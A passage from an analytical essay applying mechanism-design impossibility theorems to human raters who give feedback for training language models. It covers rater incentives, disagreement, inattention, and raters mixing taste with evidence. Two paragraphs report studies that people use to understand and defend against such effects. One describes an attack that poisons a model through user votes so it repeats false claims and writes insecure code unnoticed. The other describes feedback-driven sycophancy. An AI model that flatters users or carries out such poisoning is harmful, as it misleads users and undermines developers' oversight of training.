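If agent 1 knew what agent 2 was going to report, it would take the bet that paid out. A designer who worries about this, or who doesn't know what participants believe about each other, may want to impose the ex post requirement that truth-telling is best whatever types the others have. Bergemann and colleagues call the resulting equilibrium a posterior equilibrium. Bergemann and Morris showed in 2005 that, in a large class of settings with money, a mechanism that works for all possible beliefs must meet the ex post requirement.

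Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) proved in *The Limits of ex post Implementation* that, with multidimensional signals and interdependent values, the only deterministic rules that are ex post implementable in generic settings are constant, meaning that they pick the same outcome whatever anyone reports. The 2001 theorem excludes only efficient rules, but this one excludes every deterministic rule that uses the reports at all. It requires at least two agents with multidimensional types, whereas the 2001 theorem needs only one.

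A short companion note, *Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation* (2006), applies the theorem to an auction. Two bidders compete for an object that must go to one of them. Each bidder's type is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, (p₁, c₁) for bidder 1 and (p₂, c₂) for bidder 2. The object is worth p₁ + c₁c₂ to bidder 1 and p₂ + c₁c₂ to bidder 2.

Under the ex post requirement, each bidder faces a price that depends only on the rival's type, and wins when their own value exceeds it. Suppose the two types lie on the border between a win for bidder 1 and a win for bidder 2. If c₁ rises by a small amount e, p₁ must fall by c₂ · e to keep bidder 1's value equal to bidder 1's price. The rise in c₁ also raises bidder 2's value by c₂ · e, so bidder 2's price must rise by the same amount to keep both bidders on the border. But that price can depend only on p₁ and c₁, and the relation must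 hold for a whole range of values of c₂. This is possible only if the price does not depend on c₁ and falls by one unit for each unit that p₁ rises. A higher p₁ would then help bidder 2 win, even though it raises only bidder 1's value and so must help bidder 1, which means that no pair of prices meets the requirement.

In general, the same reasoning gives a system of differential equations that the agents' valuations must satisfy. "Generic" means that valuations satisfy these equations only by coincidence, as with the weights and the congruence condition in the 2001 theorem.

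Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023) show in *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers* that, without money, even one-dimensional types do not generally escape the problem. They list as exceptions private values and cases in which everyone has the same preferences once all the facts are known. They add that, when money is available, non-constant rules remain possible if preferences are additively separable. The weighted sums in Jehiel and Moldovanu's 2001 model have this form, because each agent's signals contribute separately to a value. A designer could run a VCG mechanism on the part of each agent's value that comes from that agent's own signals, and use transfers to cancel the rest. Each agent would then do best by reporting honestly, whatever the others' types. The rule would not be constant, but it would generally be inefficient because it would ignore everything an agent knows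 that matters to others.

The ex post requirement may be stricter than a designer needs. Suppose the auctioneer in the example runs a second-price auction and publishes only the bids. Bidders of many types could have made the same bid, so a bidder who sees it learns only the average c among those types. Jehiel and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which no bidder would want to change their bid after seeing all the bids. It fails the ex post requirement only because a bidder who learned the rival's full type might regret their bid. The construction assumes that bidders know how types are distributed.

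The 2006 theorem covers deterministic rules but not lotteries. This restriction matters for language models because they draw their answers from a probability distribution. Choosing one of two finished models is a deterministic choice, but adjusting how often a single model gives each of two answers is closer to a lottery.

### Private goods

The result of the auction example changes if the seller may keep the object. Bikhchandani sets buyer 1's price at p₂ + c₂ and buyer 2's at p₁ + c₁, and sells to a buyer whose value exceeds their price. If buyer 1's value, p₁ + c₁c₂, exceeds p₂ + c₂, it also exceeds buyer 2's value, p₂ + c₁c₂, because c₁ is at most 1. Buyer 2's value is then below buyer 2's price, so the two buyers never both qualify, and each does best by reporting their type honestly, whatever the other's type.

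The 2006 theorem does not rule out this mechanism, because its proof assumes that at least two agents care about the difference between any two outcomes. Buyer 1 doesn't care whether buyer 2 gets the object or the seller keeps it. The seller keeps the object when the buyers' values are close, so the mechanism avoids the border between giving it to one buyer and giving it to the other, which caused the contradiction. Bikhchandani extends the construction to any number of buyers, provided that each buyer's signals affect that buyer's own value at least as much as they affect any rival's.

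The mechanism is still inefficient, as it must be under the 2001 theorem. Suppose p₁ is 0.5, c₁ is 0.2, p₂ is 0.4 and c₂ is 0.8. The object is worth 0.66 to buyer 1 and 0.56 to buyer 2, but their prices are 1.2 and 0.7, so neither gets it. Bikhchandani also describes a mechanism with lower prices, p₂ + c₂² for buyer 1 and p₁ + c₁² for buyer 2, and proves that no other ex post mechanism does at least as well as this one in every case and better in some. In the example, the lower prices are 1.04 and 0.54, so the object goes to buyer 2, who values it less. The loss is 0.10, compared with 0.66 when neither buyer gets the object.

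### One shared model or many personal ones

A single model that everybody uses is a public outcome. If the developer replaces full answers with refusals, the change affects every rater. The developer also has no equivalent of an unsold object, because leaving the model unchanged is also an outcome they all care about. Bergemann and colleagues' application to language models has the same form, because the designer chooses one distribution of answers to each prompt for all the agents. Both impossibility theorems therefore apply to shared models if the other premises hold.

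Personalised models are closer to private goods, but easier to allocate in one respect, because giving one person a suitable version does not prevent anyone else from having one. Suppose the developer uses everybody's reports to choose the best version for each rater separately. Reporting honestly then improves a rater's own version, and the rater has no stake in how the report affects other people's versions. Honest reporting is therefore a best choice for every rater without any payments, even if types are multidimensional and values interdependent. This would not work for the oil drillers, because only one of them could have the land.

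This works only if raters don't care how the model answers other people and the developer can supply as many versions as it needs. Tone, length and level of detail fit these conditions well. Advice on combining medicines fits them less well if some raters worry about strangers who might misuse it. A developer that can maintain only three versions still faces a public choice about what those three will be. The behaviour that all versions inherit from a common base model is also a shared outcome.

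| Premise | Effect of dropping it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Values are interdependent | VCG is efficient for types of any dimension | Jehiel and Moldovanu |
| Types are multidimensional | Efficiency is possible under weak congruence | Jehiel and Moldovanu |
| Types are independent | Side bets can make honesty approximately best under any rule, but may need enormous stakes | Johnson and colleagues; Neeman |
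| Honesty need only be best on average | If it must be best for every type the others might have, only constant deterministic rules remain in generic settings | Jehiel and colleagues |
| At least two agents care about every choice between outcomes (2006 theorem only) | Non-constant ex post mechanisms exist for private goods, but remain inefficient | Bikhchandani |
| Transfers depend only on reports | Later data about the state can make efficiency possible | Bergemann and colleagues |

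## Whether raters resemble the agents in the theorem

The oil drillers have a stake in the outcome, have evidence that matters to a rival, and report whatever serves them best. People who rate a language model's answers may not share any of these traits. They also come from groups with little in common, including hired contractors, ordinary users, specialists, business clients and campaigners.

### What raters have at stake

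The theorem applies only if an agent cares which outcome the mechanism chooses, and paid contractors often have little reason to care. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired 3,603 people in five countries to compare answers for Community Alignment, a public dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They paid fixed hourly rates of $28 to $90, depending on education and country. A contractor on these terms earns the same whichever behaviour a developer later trains into a model, and may never use that model. The outside geologist, who could report the oil for a flat fee, is in the same position. The theorem doesn't rule out honest reports from such a person. But a flat fee also gives contractors no reason to be careful, so Zhang and colleagues added a training phase, attention tests and human audits.

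Contractors do have a stake in keeping the job. When OpenAI chose raters in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, it tended to turn away candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time (Coyne 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). This screening works like a transfer, because a rater's future earnings depend on what the rater reports. It rewards guessing what the developer thinks, and a rater with unusual knowledge can lose earnings by using it. Anthropic's researchers, also in 2022, did not filter raters by agreement and removed only a few whose work was very poor.

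Ordinary users are affected by the model, but each has little influence over it. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that nothing rewards them for judging carefully or obliges them to. Most may not bother. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public website where an AI system comments on research papers. Users voted on 690 of the 27,587 comments they saw, or 2.5%. At that rate, 1,000 people who see an answer would cast 25 votes, and 30 people with a reason to coordinate could outvote them.

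Some people care how an AI behaves even when they have nothing to gain from it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects, with both getting nothing after a rejection. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. In five experiments, these participants changed their choices to teach the AI to propose fair splits, whether or not they could benefit directly. Teaching fairness this way meant turning down money, though the amounts were small. WashU's news release *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports payouts of $1 to $6 and roughly 200 to 300 participants in each experiment. These people cared how a machine would treat others, which is enough of a stake for the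 theorem. It is less clear whether people who spend a day comparing chatbot answers would still have this motive.

Domain experts may work for a flat wage too, but their profession can give them an interest in the result. A pharmacist who rates the three behaviours in the medicines case may know how often people misread dosing advice, and may also gain customers if the model declines to answer and sends users to a pharmacy.

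Client organisations have the clearest stake. When Bergemann and colleagues apply their theory to language models, the agents are advertisers and content providers, not raters. An advertiser that bids for a place in a chatbot's sponsored text wants particular wording and knows something about how users will respond to it. Perplexity, a chatbot with a built-in search engine, had started to run such auctions when they wrote. Organised groups, such as a campaign or a firm with a product to promote, also want particular wording and know something about how users will respond, but they would act through ordinary feedback and pay nothing.

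### Extension, evidence and authority

What a rater contributes also depends on what the developer wants from raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles.

Raters who act as an extension of the developer apply its judgment to cases it has no time to decide. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way when they wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". These raters guess what the developer would prefer, and the developer can freely overrule them. The developer is not trying to maximize the sum of the raters' values, so the theorem's standard of efficiency does not apply. It need only worry that raters will substitute their preferences for its own.

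Raters can instead supply evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether a stated dose is correct, raters contribute private signals. If it concerns a community's attitudes, a good observer of the community contributes a signal about other people's preferences, while a member of a representative sample reports their own preference.

Raters who serve as authorities help decide how the model should behave, much as a legislature would. Their preferences count because of who they are, so Coyne thinks the raters should be a random or representative sample of the public. Raters with authority can also contribute private signals. Coyne's example is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US presidential election. There is a fact about who won, but Coyne argues that the public should have a say in whether the model takes a stance. Coyne compares this combination of authority and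 evidence to a jury, whose verdict carries weight because the jurors track the truth and were selected at random.

| Role | What the rater contributes | Coyne's example |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | A guess about what the developer wants | Should the tone be excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | A private signal (s) | Is the advice on dosage correct? |
| Evidence about attitudes | The rater's own preference type (θ), or a signal about other people's | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? |
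| Authority | A preference type (θ), often together with a private signal (s) | Should the model take a stance on who won the 2020 election? |

The theorem is most relevant to raters who act as jurors, because their types contain both θ and s and the developer wants both. Developers do not always make clear which role they intend. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater who reads this cannot tell whether to apply company policy, a personal view or the community's standards. Raters will probably adopt different roles, so the developer will train on a mixture of judgments made in those roles.

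Developers that consult the public may also keep the final decision. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Model Spec. After internal review, it adopted some and deferred or set aside others.

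The theorem assumes a rule fixed in advance, but its limit still applies when the developer has this discretion. Strategic raters will consider how the developer is likely to use their reports, and the revelation principle implies that a fixed rule could reproduce whatever outcome results.

### Where one rater's knowledge matters to others

Private values are plausible for tone and style. A rater who enjoys an excited tone has no reason to enjoy it less after learning that someone else finds it tiresome. The same is true of length, formatting and humour. Coyne notes that raters may know what customers like, but this information matters to the developer's business, not to how much another rater enjoys an answer.

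Medical advice is different, because a pharmacist's experience can change what a full answer is worth to everyone. Similarly, two programs may both run correctly while one contains a security flaw that only a specialist would notice. Anyone who might use that program would think less of it if they learned of the flaw. A rater who has checked the original source of a factual claim may also know something that would change everyone's opinion of the claim.

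These values are interdependent, but that alone gives no rater a reason to mislead. Suppose all raters care only that the model gives the correct dose. Once they had pooled their knowledge, they would all favour the same answer, so the pharmacist would do best by reporting honestly. The pharmacist's information matters to the others exactly as it matters to the pharmacist, so the congruence condition holds. A developer that can look up the correct dose doesn't need to ask the raters for it.

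Difficulties arise when raters also differ in what they want. Suppose the pharmacist dislikes risk more than other people and would want the model to decline even if misread advice caused little harm. The pharmacist can push the model towards declining by overstating how often misread advice causes harm. The other raters would discount the warning if they knew it came from a preference for caution, but they can't observe the pharmacist's evidence or preferences. This has the same structure as the example with sA and sB, where one agent had both evidence about full answers and a personal preference for caution.

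The premise of interdependent values therefore fits much of what language models do, but the impossibility threatens only questions on which the facts are hard to check and people would still disagree after learning them. Examples include advice about risky but legal activities and how much a model should warn people about side effects. Arithmetic falls outside this range at one extreme, since everyone wants the right answer, and tone falls outside it at the other.

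### Dimensions and independence

Raters whose types have several dimensions are easy to find. Zhang and colleagues, who also collected Community Alignment, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts, drawn from a set of 60. The researchers had prepared three of the four answers to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and another from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression.

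Most people in each country were near the middle, but a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations. Someone's place on one scale therefore doesn't determine their place on the other, so describing a type takes at least two numbers, even before adding any factual knowledge.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail what people want from an answer. It used the same participants as OpenAI's consultation, so the two sets of results are not independent evidence. After ranking four answers to a prompt, each participant scored six criteria from −10 to 10 and could add others. The cleaned data cover 986 prompts, with an average of 15.4 criteria each.

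For a question about whether universal basic income would help the US economy, the criteria included that the answer should cite real trials, present both sides, avoid hinting that poorer people are lazy, and treat a weaker incentive to work as a serious possibility. Some of these express values, while others depend partly on what a person believes about economics. The number of criteria overstates the number of dimensions because many overlap, and Hitzig and colleagues could condense most lists to four. Even so, raters satisfy the theorem's premise of multiple dimensions more clearly than any of its other premises.

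Raters also disagree often, though disagreement is harder to interpret. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowd workers and two screened experts rated each pair of answers. The two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. In 2,885 comparisons, the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The experts and the crowd workers gave different labels in 23.6% of these and chose opposite winners in 9.2%. The larger figure includes comparisons that only one group called a tie. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, Jha compared MT-Bench's creators with outside experts on 246 items and found similar rates, 30.5% and 8.5%.

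With two raters on each side, chance alone can produce such reversals, so the 9.2% may not be the share of cases in which expert knowledge changes the answer. Suppose there are no ties and every rater independently has an 80% chance of picking the same answer. The two experts agree with each other, and the two crowd workers agree with each other, with probability (0.64 + 0.04)², or about 0.46. The two pairs agree on opposite winners with probability 2 × 0.64 × 0.04, or about 0.05. So about 11% of the comparisons that survive the filter would show a reversal if experts and crowd workers did not differ at all.

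Jha's figures therefore show that labels depend heavily on who gives them, but not how much of this is due to knowledge, taste or carelessness. Community Alignment may be more useful for telling these apart. At least 10 people rated each of 2,582 prompts, and raters explained their choices in 44% of comparisons, so a researcher could check whether they appealed to facts or to preferences.

Independence is the premise that fits raters worst. Raters read the same news, share schooling and culture, and follow the same instructions. Coyne reports that OpenAI's researchers answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and that Anthropic discussed hard cases with its raters on Slack. These influences make one rater's type informative about another's, and the 2001 theorem, taken strictly, does not cover correlated types.

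Correlation between types helps a developer little in practice, because the side bets that exploit it are so hard to use. Bergemann and colleagues also point out that the impossibility holds however types are statistically related if honesty must remain best once everyone's type is known.

### Deliberate misreporting

If raters report honestly by habit, the developer doesn't need to give them an incentive to do so, and the theorem doesn't limit the developer. So it matters whether raters distort their reports to influence the model.

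In their 2024 experiments, Treiman and colleagues found that people deliberately change their choices when those choices train an AI, though the motive seems to have been fairness. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested for self-interest in three further experiments. Some participants learned that their choices would train an AI to respond to proposals in a later session, including proposals they might make themselves. Accepting every offer was the most profitable plan, because it would earn money at once and train the AI to accept stingy proposals later. Participants still rejected unfair offers, and the researchers concluded that they were acting on intuition.

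A taste for fairness can be part of a preference type, so these results don't conflict with the theorem's account of what people want. But they cast doubt on the assumption that people work out which report serves them best. The results also come from a simple game with small sums, where participants could easily see how a choice would affect the AI. A rater comparing two long answers can rarely see how the label will change the model.

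*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a determined user could steer a model. The simulated user could only write prompts and vote on the answers, as any user can. Training small open models on a few hundred of these interactions, mixed with ordinary feedback, led them to repeat false claims and write insecure code. Their scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who relied on such tests could miss the problem.

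The experiment shows that users could attack a model through their votes, but not that anyone has done so to a commercial model. The hostile votes were simulated, and in the main experiments they made up 10% of a training set of 2,000 examples, a far larger share than one user of a popular service could supply. Hillel and colleagues reply that the share may not matter, citing evidence that the absolute number of hostile examples determines whether such an attack works.

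In 2025, OpenAI disclosed that learning from user feedback had contributed to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. This was a real case of users changing a model through feedback, but it didn't require dishonesty, because users who sincerely enjoyed flattery and voted for it would have been enough.

There is little evidence that raters misreport strategically in real training, perhaps partly because strategic labels are hard to detect. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that preference labels usually have no true answer to check them against, because people may legitimately prefer different things. A false report can therefore look like an honest minority opinion. Contractors on a flat wage have so little to gain that widespread manipulation would be surprising. Organised groups and business clients have much more to gain, so the lack of documented cases is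 less reassuring in their case.

### Inattention and unsettled preferences

Carelessness explains many bad labels without any appeal to strategy. Cai and Li model it with a number η between 0 and 1 for each user's attentiveness. If a fraction p of people would prefer the first of two answers on careful reading, the user picks it with probability

1/2 + η · (p − 1/2).

A fully attentive user, with η = 1, picks the first answer with probability p, and a user with η = 0 chooses between the two answers at random. If p is 0.7 and every user has an η of 0.7, the first answer gets 64% of the votes instead of 70%.

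Errors of this kind favour neither answer, but they reduce the best-fitting gap in score from 0.85 to about 0.58. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the trained model would then give the minority's answer about once in 316 times instead of once in 4,800. Inattention here gives the minority more weight than careful voting would. A developer who saw only the totals could not distinguish inattentive raters from a more evenly divided population.

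Cai and Li propose to detect careless users by showing them one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Over many comparisons, attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often. The simplest form of the method assumes that all attentive users would favour the stronger model equally often. A careful user with unusual tastes could therefore look careless, and the developer would discard that user's reports.

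Some raters may pay attention and still have no settled preference to report. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applied a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice for the option they rejected. Raters failed to detect the swaps. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many labels express no real preference, and suggests using the consistency of a person's attitudes to decide how much weight to give a label.

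A rater without a settled view is a more basic mismatch with the theorem than a dishonest one, because the theorem assumes that each agent has a type and knows it. If a rater would have defended either answer with equal conviction, there is no truthful report for the rater to give, and it is unclear which outcome would be efficient.

The remedies also differ, because an attention test will not catch a careful liar and a payment that rewards honesty will not help when a rater has no opinion. For contractors and casual users, the evidence supports improving raters' attention and asking clear questions before trying to prevent strategic answers.

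### Choosing who rates what

The theorem applies if at least one rater resembles its agents. That rater must care about the outcome, have a type with at least two dimensions, and hold knowledge whose parts matter to others in different proportions than they matter to the rater. The cautious pharmacist qualifies, and so does an advertiser with private knowledge of its audience. A knowledgeable contractor who will never use the model does not qualify, because the contractor has no stake in the outcome.

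A developer can therefore avoid some of the problem through recruitment. For factual questions, it can recruit people who have the relevant knowledge and no stake in the answer, and pay them for their time. Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of judgment, with its own raters, instructions and checks, which would help keep disinterested experts on factual questions.

The same approach works less well for raters with authority. They have a claim to be heard partly because the model's behaviour affects them and the people they represent, so a developer cannot select them for being indifferent to it. Many of them will also know things relevant to the decision. For example, when a nurse in a representative sample votes on how a model should discuss medicines, she votes both as a member of the public and as someone who has seen what can go wrong.

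## When one answer mixes what a rater wants and what a rater knows

The nurse's vote reflects both her attitude to risk and what she has seen at work. Bergemann and colleagues model agents in this position, whose types have two dimensions even when θ and s are single numbers. Theorem 1 in the first version of their paper (December 2024) shows that in some settings of this kind, no message-driven mechanism is efficient in posterior equilibrium. The example behind the theorem uses little more than one taste and one piece of evidence per agent.

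### A taste and a piece of evidence

In the example the outcome x is a number, and agent i's utility is

−(x − θ_i − ω)².

To apply this to feedback, let x measure how cautiously a model answers questions about combining medicines. Let ω be the caution the real danger calls for, and let θ_i be the extra caution rater i personally prefers. Rater i's favourite outcome is then θ_i + ω. A rater loses 1 if the model is one unit from that favourite and 4 if it is two units away.

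Nobody knows ω for certain, but with this utility the developer can choose x as if the best estimate of ω were exact. The expected loss is the squared distance between x and the rater's favourite, calculated with that estimate, plus the variance of ω, which is the same for every x.

Take two raters and let ω = s₁ + s₂. Economists call this a wallet model, after a game in which two people bid for the combined contents of their wallets and each has looked only inside their own. The sum of the two utilities is highest halfway between the two favourites, at

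x* = (θ₁ + θ₂)/2 + s₁ + s₂.

If rater 1's taste for caution rises by one unit, x* rises by half a unit, because rater 2 does not share that taste. If rater 1's evidence of danger rises by one unit instead, x* rises by a full unit, because the evidence raises both raters' favourites. Both changes raise rater 1's own favourite by one unit, so they are equivalent for rater 1.

The setting is otherwise favourable. A stronger taste for caution or a greater danger always makes a rater want a more cautious model. If the developer already knew either θ₁ or s₁, rater 1's type would reduce to one number, and the developer could use payments to make reporting that number honestly rater 1's best choice.

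### Payments that cannot be combined

Bergemann and colleagues prove the theorem by showing that the transfers needed for honest reports of preferences conflict with those needed for honest reports of information. With two raters, the proof takes only a few steps.

Suppose rater 1 likes caution more than rater 2 does, by d = θ₁ − θ₂. At the efficient outcome, the model is d/2 less cautious than rater 1 would like. A small increase e in x is therefore worth about d · e to rater 1, which gives rater 1 a reason to exaggerate.

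Exaggerating the evidence by one unit raises x by one unit. The developer must charge rater 1 an extra d for each unit of danger reported to remove the temptation to exaggerate. Exaggerating the taste by one unit raises x by only half a unit, so the charge for taste must rise by d/2 per unit.

The charge for taste is the ordinary VCG charge. As θ₁ rises from θ₂, this charge grows to d²/4, which is rater 2's loss from the model being d/2 away from rater 2's favourite.

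The charge for evidence is more awkward because its price, d, depends on rater 1's taste. If rater 1 likes caution more than rater 2 does, rater 1 must pay to report danger. If rater 1 likes it less, the developer must pay rater 1 for the same report, because the report pushes the model away from what rater 1 wants. So the developer can't set the right price without knowing rater 1's taste, and rater 1 can change the price by misreporting it.

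No schedule of charges solves this. Suppose θ₂ is 0, and compare rater 1's reports (0, 0) and (2, 2), where the first number is the taste and the second is the evidence. If the taste rises to 2 first, that adds 2²/4 = 1 to the charge. The price of evidence is then 2 per unit, so raising the evidence to 2 adds 4, for a total of 5. If the evidence rises first, its price is 0 because the taste is still 0, so this step adds nothing. Raising the taste to 2 then adds 1, for a total of 1. The charge for (2, 2) would have to exceed the charge for (0, 0) by both 5 and 1, which is impossible.

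As with Jehiel and Moldovanu's mountain, two paths to the same report imply different total charges. The conflict doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If each unit of rater 1's evidence moved ω by w, the price of evidence would be w · d, which would still rise with rater 1's taste, while the price of taste would still not depend on the evidence. The charges are compatible only if w is zero, which means rater 1 has only taste to report and no relevant evidence.

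### Two types that behave alike

The same impossibility follows without calculus from a few of rater 1's possible types. Suppose rater 2 has θ = s = 0 and rater 1 knows this. In a posterior equilibrium, honesty must still be rater 1's best choice.

| Rater 1's type (θ, s) | Rater 1's favourite | Rater 2's favourite | Efficient x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Type (2, 0) simply likes caution, while type (0, 2) doesn't especially like it but knows of a danger. In both cases rater 1's payoff is −(x − 2)² plus any payment received, so the two types rank every combination of outcome and payment identically. Efficiency, however, requires x = 1 for one type and x = 2 for the other.

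The developer could try to make rater 1 indifferent by paying exactly 1 more when x is 1 than when x is 2. Both types would then find the two outcomes equally good and gain nothing by lying. If these were the only two types, this would satisfy incentive compatibility, which requires only that no lie is better than the truth. The arrangement fails here because rater 1 could also be of other types. Dasgupta and Maskin ruled out such arrangements by assumption in their oil example.

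With rater 2's report fixed, the payment to rater 1 can depend only on x. If two reports led to the same x but different payments, nobody would send the one that paid less. All of rater 1's types whose taste and evidence add up to 2 have the same favourite outcome, 2, but their efficient outcomes range from 1 to 2, depending on how much of the total is evidence. For all of them to report honestly, every x in that range must leave them equally well off, so the payment must be (x − 2)² plus a constant for x between 1 and 2.

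The same reasoning applies to types whose taste and evidence add up to 3. Their efficient outcomes range from 1.5 to 3, so on that interval the payment must be (x − 3)² plus a constant. The two intervals overlap between 1.5 and 2, where the two formulas disagree. As x goes from 1.5 to 2, the payment must fall by 0.25 under the earlier formula and by 1.25 under this one.

Four types are enough to produce the contradiction:

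| Type (θ, s) | Favourite | Efficient x | How much more x = 1.5 must pay than x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1.25 |

If the difference in payment is less than 1.25, type (3, 0) will pose as type (2, 1) to get a more cautious model. If it is more than 0.25, type (0, 2) will pose as type (1, 1) and accept a less cautious model for the money. Every difference is below 1.25 or above 0.25, so at least one of these types will misreport. Lotteries over outcomes do not help either, because each type has only one efficient x and any other value lowers the total.

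### What the developer can still learn

Rater 1's choices can reveal the sum θ₁ + s₁, which determines rater 1's favourite, but not how the sum divides into taste and evidence. As in the example with sA and sB, the developer can ask for the sum and average over the possible ways of dividing it. Dasgupta and Maskin showed that, under suitable conditions, a generalised Vickrey auction based on such averages is as efficient as incentives allow, provided that bidders with identical preferences behave identically.

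Suppose θ₁ and s₁ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 3, while rater 2 still has θ = s = 0. For any given sum θ₁ + s₁, on average half is taste and half is evidence. Since taste counts for half as much as evidence in x*, the best guess at the efficient outcome is three quarters of the sum. The developer can get this outcome by letting rater 1 choose x and charging x²/3. If rater 1's favourite is 2, she chooses 1.5 and pays 0.75.

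This compromise makes the model too cautious when rater 1 is type (2, 0) and not cautious enough when rater 1 is type (0, 2). In each case the two raters together lose 0.5 compared with the efficient outcome. The loss averages about 0.17 over all the types whose favourite is 2. The developer has to accept some error in both directions, because any rule that gives less weight to taste also gives less weight to warnings.

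### The same vote for two reasons

In an ordinary comparison, a rater who likes caution and a rater who knows of a danger both pick the answer with the warning. The developer would like to treat the first vote as a taste to be balanced against other raters' tastes, and the second as evidence that should change the model for everybody.

Coyne draws a similar distinction through a different argument. A developer may be able to defend reducing raters' judgments of an objective fact to a single verdict. But when the judgments reveal a community's attitudes, the developer wants to measure the spread of opinion, so the percentage of raters giving each answer should go into training. Coyne also shows how a question's wording can call for one kind of judgment or the other. Asking whether an answer is true, given what the rater knows, calls for evidence, while asking whether the system should be able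 to produce it at all invites the rater to exercise authority.

Better wording would help raters who are willing to separate their preferences from their evidence, but it would not stop a rater who wants to influence the result from mixing them. A form with one box for taste and another for evidence is a direct mechanism. With two raters and no payments, each unit entered in the taste box moves the model by half a unit, and each unit entered in the evidence box moves it by a full one. A rater who likes caution will therefore want to use the evidence box. The rater could do this without inventing an accident, by leaning towards the higher end of an honest range of uncertainty. With 100 raters, a unit of taste would move the model by only a hundredth of a unit, so the temptation would be greater if the developer still gave each rater's evidence full weight.

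Asking raters only for evidence, not taste, does not solve the problem either. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) studies an expert who advises on a yes-or-no decision and privately cares which way it goes. The decision-maker asks only for the expert's belief and can settle payments after the true state becomes public. These payments can reward accurate forecasts, but if honesty must be exactly optimal for experts with different preferences, the decision cannot respond to the forecast at all. A payment that just offsets one expert's temptation to distort the forecast is too large or too small for an expert whose preference differs even slightly. If the decision-maker knows the expert's preference, compensation can offset the temptation.

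Developers can check some facts themselves instead of relying on raters for them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a project to curate comparisons for training reward models. The team divided a set of trusted comparisons into objective and subjective pairs. More than 90% of the objective pairs mainly involved looking up information, solving mathematics or coding problems, or applying knowledge of a subject. People working with language models matched the original labels better than people working alone, especially on the objective pairs, where models with tools were good at verification.

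Sorting whole comparisons in this way does not work for mixed cases. A choice between a full answer and a warning about two medicines may depend both on an unrecorded danger and on how much risk a person tolerates, and a single label for the whole comparison cannot separate these factors.

Evidence that a rater can document is easier to use. The impossibility theorem assumes that type (2, 0) can send any report that type (0, 2) can send. If the developer gives weight only to dangers backed by an incident record, a rater who merely likes caution has no record to attach, so that assumption no longer holds. But the developer then ignores experience that nobody wrote down, which may be much of what a pharmacist or a nurse has to offer.

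### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 1 shows that failing cases exist, which a single example is enough to prove. It does not show that every combination of private tastes and private evidence causes a failure, and it does not measure the loss. Jehiel and Moldovanu's congruence condition is the better guide to how common failures are. In the quadratic example, the problem disappears if the developer knows everyone's tastes. It also disappears if each rater's taste for caution rises in step with that rater's evidence of danger, because one number then describes the whole type.

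Bergemann and colleagues use posterior equilibrium, and they leave open questions about the weaker requirement that honesty be best only on average. In the two-rater example, the weaker requirement makes no difference if the raters' types are independent. Rater 1 then averages over rater 2's possible types, but the average payoff from any report still depends on rater 1's taste and evidence only through their sum. Types (2, 0) and (0, 2) therefore still rank all reports identically, and the four types in the table lead to the same contradiction. If both raters have noisy evidence about the same danger, their signals will normally be correlated. Side bets could then help under the weaker requirement, though their practical difficulties would remain.

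The intended setting also differs from model training, since the 2024 version is meant for advertisers and content providers, not raters. In the abstract of the 2025 revision, Bergemann and colleagues still report that standard mechanisms fail in such settings, and they name advertising auctions, AI shopping assistants and procurement as applications. In all versions, the negative result is the starting point for mechanisms that base payments on data gathered after the outcome.

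Raters who give training feedback differ from these parties in two ways, which have opposite effects. A contractor with no stake in the model does not have the quadratic utility, and so has no taste to disguise as evidence. A rater who does have a stake usually faces no charge for exaggerating. In the example, type (2, 0) could then claim to be type (0, 2) and get x = 2 without paying, so the developer would do worse than under the x²/3 charge.

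## How much is lost when there are many raters

The impossibility theorem rules out exact efficiency, but it doesn't establish how much efficiency a developer must lose. That loss depends largely on how much one rater can change the developer's beliefs about the world. When thousands of raters have similar evidence, no single report changes those beliefs much.

### Informational size

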